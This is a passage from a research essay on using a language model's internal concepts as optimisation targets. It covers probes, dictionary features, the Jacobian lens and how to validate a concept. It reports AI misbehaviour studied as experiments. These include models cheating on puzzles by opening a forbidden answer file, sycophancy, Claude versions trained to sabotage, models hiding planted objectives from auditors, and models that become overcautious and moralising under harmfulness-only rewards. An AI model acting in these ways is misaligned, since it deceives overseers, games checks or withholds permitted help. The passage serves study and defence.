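| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing. The researchers also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature fired. The predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained version and about 87 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

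Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline did so on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on sparse probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on causal editing. Full training always gave significantly better reconstruction, and it did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two tests. So training does help, though much less than the raw scores suggest.

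The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, training still controls when a feature fires. A feature could learn to fire only on polite sentences, and people would reasonably call it a politeness feature even though its direction was random. The soft-frozen version also lets the direction move, within a limit. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept, but a feature can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. With the limit at 0.95, the most it could reach is about 0.3. Korznikov and colleagues found that causal editing then fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64, which is harder to explain by partial learning.

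The results therefore show that a clear description and a good probing score are weak evidence for a feature's direction, not that dictionary features are meaningless. The paper calls its results a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. With 73,728 features, one will probably fit a concept such as "positive review" fairly well by luck. The same would apply to a researcher searching a large dictionary for the feature that best fits "good for people". If she then used that feature's direction as a probe to get around absorption, she would be relying on the part of the feature that these tests check least.

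### Known and unknown concepts

A researcher who already has labelled examples could train an ordinary probe instead. Two comparisons from 2025 favour this. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes on the activations detected harmful requests better than probes on dictionary features, especially when the kind of request was unfamiliar. Their team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionary features under conditions that should favour them, such as scarce or noisy labels, and found that they did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over good conventional methods. For steering, Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) in which even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders.

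Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) defend dictionaries in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If someone can already name and label a concept, a probe has the advantage because it trains directly on the labels. A dictionary is useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the base64 feature that responded to encoded readable text.

This defence seems right, and it suggests that dictionaries could help with retargeting by pointing researchers to rival concepts they would otherwise have missed. Using a feature as the target would instead mean acting on a known concept, which dictionaries have done poorly at. If a probe for "what the user intends" overlaps with dictionary features for flattery and for confident phrasing, for example, then both are rivals to test. It would matter less if some of these features were artefacts of the seed, since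 a false lead would only result in an unnecessary test. The list of rivals would probably be incomplete, because the artificial experiments suggest that dictionaries miss rare features.

### Directions computed from the model

The Jacobian lens finds directions without training a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that makes the model more disposed to say it, immediately or later.

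The method estimates how a small change to the activation h at one layer would change the activation at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The model already has a matrix W that turns its final activation into a score for every vocabulary item, so each row of WJ is the direction for one item. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it was doing in that prompt.

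The method that finds these directions uses no random seed, and the vocabulary determines how many there are. Two teams with the same model and similar prompts should therefore get nearly the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main results held when they varied the number of prompts and other details. *J-Space*, a blog post on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

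Swapping the directions also changes the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It chose soccer, but when they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers also split ordinary concept directions, found by subtracting average activations, into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

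Some of the directions that affected behaviour represented values. After the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, words such as "honest" and "integrity" became prominent in the lens during ordinary tasks, and the model behaved better on them. Ablating these representations largely reversed the improvement.

The lens depends less on arbitrary choices than a dictionary does, but it depends on the model's vocabulary. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, which excludes "what the user intends". Researchers could combine several lens directions, but they would have to decide how many to allow. Gurnee and colleagues describe their own limit, usually 25 or fewer, as somewhat arbitrary. Together, these combinations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.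 A concept that the model uses but isn't disposed to put into words could lie entirely in the remaining variance. For instance, when the model predicted the next word of a passage, it chose the right part of speech or tense, but the name of that property didn't appear in the lens.

Even a concept with its own word may not be the one researchers want. The direction for "good" presumably covers good grammar and good watches as well as good deeds. And because the lens defines a direction by what it makes the model more likely to say, the direction for "honest" could represent what the model would call honest, which is close to one of the rival concepts the target has to exclude.

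## What has happened when models were optimised toward internal concepts?

Researchers can optimise a concept's score by changing a model's input, choosing among its outputs, or changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With the toy tree direction, they could search for the string of words with the highest tree score, have the model write a hundred stories and keep the top scorer, or train the model until its stories score higher. A search over inputs can try any string, so it leaves the base distribution most easily. Choosing among outputs is limited to texts the model might have written anyway. Training changes which texts the model might write, and the size of that change depends on how long training runs and what else the reward includes.

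### Pictures and prompts that maximise a feature

Researchers first optimised inputs to learn what parts of image-recognition networks respond to. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They start from random noise, calculate how changing each pixel slightly would affect a chosen neuron, adjust the image to activate that neuron more strongly, and repeat. Google Research's post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression from edges in early layers to textures, patterns and then parts of objects in later ones.

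Without further constraints, though, the method produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly and don't occur in photographs. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the neuron normally detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates. Researchers get recognisable pictures by restricting the search. They can penalise fine detail, require the neuron to keep responding when the image shifts or rotates, or allow only images that resemble real photographs. Tighter restrictions give more realistic pictures, but make it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the restriction.

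A clear picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to. A picture optimised to activate one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures for the same neuron that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

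Text is harder to optimise because there is nothing halfway between two words. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) got around this by swapping one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. They started with random prompts of 12 tokens, used the model's gradients to shortlist replacements that might raise the score, tried some of them and kept the best. They also rewarded fluency, meaning the probability a language model assigns to the text, and worked on eight prompts at once, each with a different balance between fluency and score.

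One neuron in Pythia 12B, an open language model, responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". A fairly normal prompt ending in "so for example" scored 7.3, while "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" scored 10.1, among the highest. Optimising prompts for this neuron also produced misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "example f.ie.", which would be very hard to find in ordinary text. At similar levels of fluency, the best optimised prompts scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than anything in a sample of 500 million tokens.

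Readers can learn a lot about the neuron from these prompts, but the prompts are poor examples of the concept. A reader can guess from "example f.ie." that the neuron detects ways of introducing an example, even though the string doesn't introduce one. A search for the highest tree score could return a similar jumble.

The top prompts also showed only part of the neuron's behaviour. Almost all prompts that scored above 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts scored up to 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that the highest-scoring prompts can mislead when they don't represent how a feature typically works.

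They also optimised prompts for random directions in activation space. The optimised prompts scored higher than the best text found in a scan of 100 million tokens of real text, but only when the method could use text well outside the normal range. When they kept only reasonably fluent prompts, the scan did slightly better. The higher scores therefore came from using text unlike ordinary language.

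This kind of search can apply strong selection with little compute. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a score 7.5 standard deviations above the average for random prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, finding one that high by random sampling would take about 2^45 prompts, or 45 bits of selection. One run of their method took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### How far can the top-scoring text be trusted?

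Later work has applied the technique to dictionary features. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, describes these features as more precise targets than neurons. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared four search methods on 486 dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B. For 60 features, three raters, one of them an author, judged whether the optimised prompts made the feature's pattern visible. Alongside the prompts, the raters saw a description of the feature and its top examples from real text.

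When a prompt scored higher than any example in the dataset, the raters nearly always found the pattern in it. Lower-scoring prompts were less reliable. The correlation between a prompt's score and its rating was 0.65 for the simplest method. Rewarding fluency did not make the prompts significantly easier to interpret, even though the simplest method usually produces gibberish.

So a very high score on a dictionary feature usually does come from the pattern that the feature detects, at least for features like these, which is better than the early image experiments might suggest. But the raters were asked whether a pattern was recognisable, and an exaggerated version of the pattern can pass that test. Many of the features were also quite concrete. In a further experiment, Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, and found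 a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. It is easy to see why this prompt scored well on both features, but a prompt that scored well on "what the user intends" would be much harder to judge.

Failing to find a strange high-scoring prompt is also only weak evidence that none exists. The searches often got stuck, and runs of the same method from the same starting prompt typically ended with scores that differed by a fifth of the dataset maximum. In Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the best score in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

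### Rewarding a model for fixing its own mistakes

The most impressive use of an internal concept as a target concerns hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion parameters, to retract or correct its own false claims. Their procedure was:

1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picks out the checkable claims and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
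2. The researchers train one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to predict from its activations whether a claim is hallucinated.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt that asks it to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. Gemini grades a set of these responses. The researchers use the grades to train a probe for good retractions and another for good corrections.
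5. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each new response, and the relevant probe scores the copy's activations. The original model also judges, in words, whether the response is legible and has enough substance.
6. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the scores for legibility and substance. Training adjusts Gemma to earn more of it, over 360 steps.

Because the copy is frozen, the model in training can raise the probe's score only by writing different text. Multiplying the scores also limits the reward for text that the probe scores too highly. For example, a sensible correction that scores 0.8 on the probe and 0.9 on each of the other two measures would get a reward of 0.65, while a garbled string that scores 0.99 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility would get at most 0.1.

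When Gemma answers new questions, it writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The researchers choose between retraction and correction by majority vote, then keep the response of that kind with the highest probe score. They insert it into the answer, and Gemma continues from there.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from placing the corrections in the text, which made the rest of the model's answer more accurate. The last 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved the errors they addressed.

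The largest part of the gain therefore came from letting the model see its corrections as it wrote. The original Gemma, without any training toward the concept, had a reduction of very roughly 30 per cent when it was given the same monitoring and its own corrections were placed in the text. Training and selection by the probes account for much of the difference between that figure and the 58 per cent reduction.

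Using probes to choose among outputs also worked without training the model. Prasad and colleagues drew up to 256 responses to each hallucination from the original model and used the probes to choose among them. The success rate was still rising at 256 responses, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma chose by rating the responses in words. The activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma didn't use when asked for a rating. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every response.

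### A real success on a mild test

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the training had made the model's answers worse in other ways. A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained model, used on its own, made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. When Gemini compared pairs of answers that weren't labelled by model, it chose the trained model's in 50.9 per cent of cases. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge. These checks make it unlikely that the training rewarded vagueness or brevity instead of accuracy.

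But the task was unusually favourable. People can look up whether a bridge opened in 1932, so Gemini could label thousands of examples and check the results with web search. The probes also only had to recognise good retractions and corrections of particular claims, rather than score plans of a kind that nobody had labelled.

The optimisation was moderate too. Picking the best of 32 is about 5 bits of selection and picking the best of 256 is about 8, both within the range where Gao and colleagues found that many reward models still help. Every candidate was a response Gemma was reasonably likely to write. By the ε/q bound, rare responses that fooled the probes would have had little chance of being chosen.

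Besides the located concept, the reward included scores for legibility and substance, which ruled out many ways of satisfying the probes. It also included a term that kept corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40. Without that term, the model might have retracted claims more often, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it.

Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final evaluation, using much the same prompts and tools. The evaluation therefore does little to distinguish a probe for true corrections from a probe for corrections Gemini would accept, which could have scored as well. Prasad and colleagues audited many labels by hand, so Gemini's judgements are unlikely to differ much from the truth on these questions. They say that further optimisation might still weaken their safeguards.

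### Training a model away from toxicity

Other experiments have trained models to avoid a concept. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without chat training, write five replies to each of a set of toxic online comments. A probe scored the activations from each reply for toxicity. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest score to the one with the highest.

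On 100 new comments, the share of toxic replies fell from 23 per cent to 14 per cent with one probe and 15 per cent with ten. When a separate text classifier picked the replies instead, the share fell to 11 per cent. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers also used it to label the 500 examples each probe was trained on and to judge the final replies. Wehner and Fritz did not expect the probes to beat the classifier, since toxicity is visible in the text, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept for harder cases such as dishonesty.

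Their ten probes came from different samples of the same data and had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.25. A strong search could therefore have a different goal depending on which probe it optimised for, as it could with the matched dictionary features of Paulo and Belrose.

The probes helped much less when the researchers added the toxicity score as a penalty while training the model to imitate toxic comments. This training raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent without the penalty and to 35 per cent with it. The researchers ran each method only once, and the difference between 38 and 35 per cent is three replies out of 100.

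### Shaping what a model relies on

A model may need to represent a concept that it shouldn't use for a particular decision. For example, a program that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender but shouldn't use it to score the application. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rules like this, about what a model relies on, from rules about what it expresses. The paper uses the term Mechanistic Shaping for training models to follow either kind of rule.

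The researchers used pictures of land birds and water birds to test whether a network relied on the background. In training, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the network could predict the labels from the background alone. The researchers found a direction for the background by showing the network 64 other birds against both backgrounds and subtracting the average activation for one background from the average for the other. During training, they penalised the network when moving an activation along this direction would change its answer.

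With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 per cent. Applying the penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. In feature visualisation, pictures that maximised the ordinary network's score for a type of bird contained branches or water, while those for the networks trained with the penalties contained birds.

When most of the network was fixed, penalising the direction given by the difference between average activations produced about 90 per cent accuracy on the worst combination. Penalising the direction from a trained probe produced about 80 per cent, although both directions came from the same labelled images. A direction chosen to detect a concept well is therefore not always the best one for changing how a network uses it.

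Dictionary features helped when nobody had named the misleading cue. In chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often have a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. A language model searched a dictionary for features that seemed unrelated to the disease, and found ones for tubes, heart monitor leads and image borders. In several cases, penalising reliance on the directions derived from these features worked at least as well as training on balanced data. This supports Kenny Peng and colleagues' argument that dictionaries are most useful for discovering unknown concepts.

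In language models, the researchers reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They studied a stage of training that makes OLMo 3, an open model, more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects to it. Fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples helped little. When the researchers penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction, sycophancy stayed near its level before that stage, and the model still gained most of the intended abilities. The method also worked on related models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

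One experiment tested expression in a number puzzle where Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, could cheat by opening a file containing the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, cheating rose from about 15 to 100 per cent of attempts within ten updates. Subtracting a cheating score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and by the end of training the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. A score based on a random direction had no such effect, so the choice of direction mattered.

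The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. On these, the trained model opened the forbidden file in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the original model. The rate of honest solutions was highest, at 71 per cent, when a frozen model supplied the cheating score, and was 48 to 60 per cent when the model in training supplied it. But the frozen model was also larger, which may explain some of its advantage.

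The number puzzle made honesty easy to learn. The answer was always the lowest number in a range the model was given, so the model could earn the full reward without cheating. Searching for good plans may involve a harder trade-off if the plans that best achieve the goal are also the ones people would object to.

### When the harmfulness score is the whole reward

In the puzzle, the ordinary reward still defined the model's goal. Fel and colleagues ran an experiment on harmful requests in which an internal harmfulness score was the entire reward, with a separate penalty to keep the model's text close to that of a reference model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

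Their main method scored each answer along a direction for harmfulness in a frozen copy of the original model. They compared it with an earlier method that retrained its probe after every update and applied the probe's score directly to the activations of the model in training. Training against a reading can also change what the reading means, so they judged the answers with a separate grader. For Mistral, the results were:

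| | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe requests answered | New safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Continuously updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Refitted direction, used as a reward | 0.01 | 80% | 72% |
| Direction in a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

The results for Llama were similar, with harmfulness at 0.01 for the frozen reader and 0.19 for the updated probe. No strength of the updated probe brought harmfulness below 0.15 while keeping the model as useful as the researchers required.

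Freezing doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the third row of the table, the researchers refitted the direction after every update, and harmfulness fell by about as much. The methods also differed in how the researchers found the direction and how they used its score in training. The harmfulness experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole method than for frozen readers in particular, and it used only one run per setting.

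The less harmful models also refused more safe requests. For each method, the researchers chose the version of the model with the least harmful answers among those that answered at least 80 per cent of a set of safe requests. With the frozen reader, Mistral only just met this threshold, and it answered 67 per cent of safe requests not used in the selection. The original model also did worse on these new requests, so they were probably harder. Still, choosing the least harmful version favours one that refuses as much as the threshold allows.

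Longer training made this worse. The answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Those scores may well have been correct, because a refusal rarely contains anything harmful. The answers got worse because the reward left out usefulness, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimisation sacrifices whatever the target omits. Better interpretability would not have fixed this, because even a perfectly accurate direction for harmfulness is a bad target by itself.

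### How far is this from a powerful search?

These experiments all optimised for concepts narrower than "what the user intends", and the researchers could check each one without relying on the internal score. They could look up a fact, see whether a model had opened a file, or run a toxicity classifier on its replies, but they would have no such check for human values.

Most of the training also pushed models away from something bad, such as toxicity or cheating. Once the behaviour is gone, there is little left to remove, so the pressure from the score eases. But a concept such as "good for people" has no obvious point at which a plan is good enough, so a search could keep looking for higher scores indefinitely. The moralising answers suggest that even training against harm can continue after the harm is gone if the score keeps rewarding small improvements.

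None of these experiments combined a search as strong as prompt optimisation with outputs that people would act on. Prompt optimisation reached scores that would take dozens of bits of selection to find by sampling, but the targets were neurons and dictionary features, and many of the winning prompts were odd strings with no practical use. The hallucination experiment produced text that people would want, but it selected among a few dozen likely responses. A limited trial that combined the two could be a useful test before anyone relied on an internal concept as a target.

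Plans would also be harder to score, as with the moral directions, because nobody has written down the plans' consequences. Fel and colleagues argue that larger models represent abstract concepts more clearly, which might help, but they leave open whether their own results will hold in the largest models.

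## How could a concept be validated before a search is pointed at it?

A trial that optimises for an internal concept and produces usable plans would come late in any validation, after less demanding tests had eliminated most of the wrong candidates. To check claims about a model's internals, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers define the scope of the claim and what would count as success, choose baselines such as random directions, vary seeds and settings, and report failures as well as favourable results. This procedure doesn't test what happens when something optimises for the concept, so a concept used as a search target needs further validation.

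Suppose an AI plans home renovations, and its developers want to point its search at "what the user intends".

### What to write down first

The developers should begin by listing rival concepts. Imagine a customer who uses a wheelchair and sends a photo of a kitchen she likes. The kitchen in the photo has high shelves. Her own kitchen has dangerous wiring that she doesn't know about. Four concepts that usually agree would then favour different plans:

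| Concept | Shelves | Wiring |
|---|---|---|
| What she intends | Low | Repair |
| What she will approve of | Low | Leave |
| What she literally asked for | High | Leave |
| What most customers want | High | Repair |

Two yes-or-no questions about a plan are enough to separate all four. The developers can add any rivals that dictionary features suggest. The list will still be incomplete, and no later step fully makes up for a missing rival.

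Researchers should also decide in advance which results would make them stop. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did this for a simpler question, whether 13 published models really had the hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed an unmodified model's, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and without criteria fixed in advance, it would have been easy to find reasons to keep some of the other six.

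The developers of the renovation planner might decide to stop if the located concept fits any rival concept better than it fits intention, or if a test search selects even one seriously bad plan out of 300. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like these are partly arbitrary. They are still useful if people can't change them after seeing the results.

If a candidate concept fails, adjusting it and running the same tests again is not enough. If each wrong concept has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64 per cent of the time. Trying candidates until one passes is itself a search that uses test results as a proxy for correctness, so each new candidate needs fresh test cases.

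### Locating the concept more than once

Next, the developers locate the concept by methods that are likely to fail in different ways. They might take the difference in average activations between requests with the same wording but different intentions, train a probe on customers' later verdicts, and combine Jacobian lens directions for words such as "wants" and "means". They would also repeat the training with other seeds and data samples. A candidate that appears with only one method or one seed is probably an artefact, as many dictionary features seem to be.

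Developers should check whether different readings of the concept, such as scores from two probes, match on the highest-ranked plans, because those matter most to a search. Two probes' scores can match on almost every ordinary plan and still differ on the few that each probe ranks highest. Developers could take the top 1 per cent of plans on one reading and see whether the other readings also place them near the top.

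When several methods agree, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one method, but they can still agree on the wrong concept. If they all depend on customers' verdicts, they may all identify customer approval instead of the intended concept. Labels from different sources would help, unless the model represents the two as a single concept.

### Separating intention from its rivals

The developers then test cases where the rivals disagree, which requires someone to know what the user intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same problem for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they currently lack them. A model that tells a user something false might be trying to mislead him, playing a role it thinks he asked for,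 or repeating something the prompt led it to believe. To choose the right label, researchers have to work out what the model believes and wants.

People's actions are ambiguous in the same way. A customer who picks cheap tiles may want to save money, or she may wrongly believe that they will last as long as the expensive ones. The developers could get reliable labels by writing the intention down before anyone makes a request. They could give actors sealed briefs, such as "You want a safe kitchen that you can use from a wheelchair, for under £15,000". The actors would ask for the kitchen in their own words, with the omissions and mistakes of real customers, and judges would compare each plan with the brief.

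This would distinguish intention from approval much better than a satisfaction survey. But a brief is explicit, and real customers often have only a vague idea of what they want. A concept that works for the actors could fail for customers who haven't made up their minds.

If these cases favour intention, the developers can intervene on the model to test whether it uses the located concept separately from neighbouring concepts. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called specificity, which is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose ablating the located direction lowers the share of plans that repair the wiring by 30 percentage points, and lowers the share with tiles the customer will like and the share that copy the photo exactly by 10 points each. The specificity is then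 30 / (30 + 10 + 10), or 0.6.

If the developers had used only irrelevant controls, such as the model's spelling accuracy, the specificity might have been 1. The controls for a search target should therefore be the rivals on the list. A good result would show that the model handles intention and approval separately in the cases tested, but the model might still merge them in an untested kind of plan.

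### A weak search in a sandbox

In the next step, a search chooses the cases, which people have chosen until now. The model writes ten plans for each customer, and the developers keep the one with the highest intention score. They repeat this with 100 plans and then 1,000. Nobody builds the kitchens. Electricians, builders and people who have read the sealed briefs judge the winning plans without seeing their scores.

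If the judges' ratings keep rising as the search gets stronger, the concept is reliable under that much selection. If the ratings fall while the concept's scores keep rising, the search has begun to exploit errors in the concept, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. The developers should then stop. The judges must not rely on the located concept or on another reading of the same model, because another reading could have the same errors.

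They should also read individual plans instead of relying on averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic with five versions of its Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor held a large number of test conversations with the models. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, although some conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage. This evidence got lost among many examples of milder misbehaviour. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. (This was a fairly easy test, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment.)

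A weak search will reveal the concept's common errors and some of its rare ones, but its plans stay close to those the model would write anyway, so it can't show what a stronger search would find. The developers could also run a prompt optimiser to look for strange texts with very high intention scores. If they found a garbled plan that scored better than every sensible one, they would know the concept has a gap.

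### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose the developers test the concept on n ordinary plans and find no failures. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. They can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure the limit is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

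By the ε/q bound, a search with b bits of selection picks a bad plan with probability at most ε · 2ᵇ. Putting 3/n in place of ε, and requiring the result to be no more than an acceptable risk δ, gives

n = 3 · 2ᵇ / δ.

With δ at 1 per cent, the number of tests grows as follows:

| Selection strength | Roughly equivalent to | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 bits | Best of 10 | 3,000 |
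| 6.6 bits | Best of 100 | 30,000 |
| 13.3 bits | Best of 10,000 | 3 million |
| 20 bits | Best of a million | About 310 million |

This formula is a rough calculation from two simple bounds, not a published result. It assumes that the developers draw their tests independently from the base distribution and judge every one correctly.

Test cases often don't look like ordinary use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily an automated auditor's conversations could be told apart from real ones. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, the auditor's average "realism win rate" was 4.6 per cent. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code.

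Systematic errors in judging can be worse, because more tests don't reduce them. If no judge checks the wiring, 310 million successful tests provide no evidence about it.

The developers can judge far fewer plans if they run the search first and judge only the plans it selects. If 300 independently selected plans are all good, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such plans are bad, however selective the search was. At 20 bits, each selected plan is the best of about a million, so the model would have to write and score about 310 million plans, but people would have to judge only 300. The result applies only to the search the developers ran, on requests like those in the test.

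This saving doesn't extend to a strong search, so sampling alone can't certify one. Prompt optimisation has reached scores that would take about 45 bits of selection to find by sampling, and finding 300 such winners that way would take about 10¹⁶ plans. If the developers instead ran the strong search and judged what it selected, they would be relying on people to judge plans that no person would have thought of, chosen for their high scores on a concept that might be wrong. If people could reliably judge such plans, the developers would have much less need for the concept.

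### What a structural argument would have to supply

A researcher could instead argue from how the network computes the score. In the toy network with a normally inactive pathway, the output would equal x on every ordinary input she tried. But if she read the weights, she would see that activating the second hidden number would raise the output without raising x. She could then try to prove that no possible input activates it.

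For "what the user intends", the argument would have to cover every way a plan can raise the score, including ways that ordinary plans never use. It would have to show a limit on how far the score can be from the true value for any plan the search can reach, which is Wentworth's condition that a measure be approximately right everywhere. It would also have to hold as the network learns.

A limit on the score's error makes sense only if something defines the true value. Nobody has a formula for a customer's intentions, so even a complete understanding of the network would leave the true value undefined. None of the work on probes or dictionaries comes close to a complete understanding of how a large model computes an abstract concept.

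### Trials where someone planted the answer

Researchers can test a validation method by planting a hidden aim in a model and seeing whether other people find it. They can't test the method on real human intentions without already knowing how to identify them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal this. Teams of researchers who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

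People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that when AI agents played it instead, a single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

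*AuditBench* provides a much larger set of planted answers, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

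The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped with particular behaviours. Steering the models toward honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. For the hardest type of model, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

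One of the investigator's failures involved a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The dictionary features pointed to the format of programming problems. Despite this clue, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis and hard to come up with the right one.

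The developers of the renovation planner start with a hypothesis, which makes their task easier than an open-ended audit. But they also have to think of rival hypotheses, and there they have no advantage over the investigator.

### Why success on planted aims may not carry over

How easily researchers can find a planted behaviour depends heavily on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

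With this tool, an investigator identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. The most realistic training method, which worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original training, gave the lowest or second-lowest results with the oracle in essentially every comparison of the directly trained models. So an aim that develops in ordinary training may be harder to identify than most planted ones.

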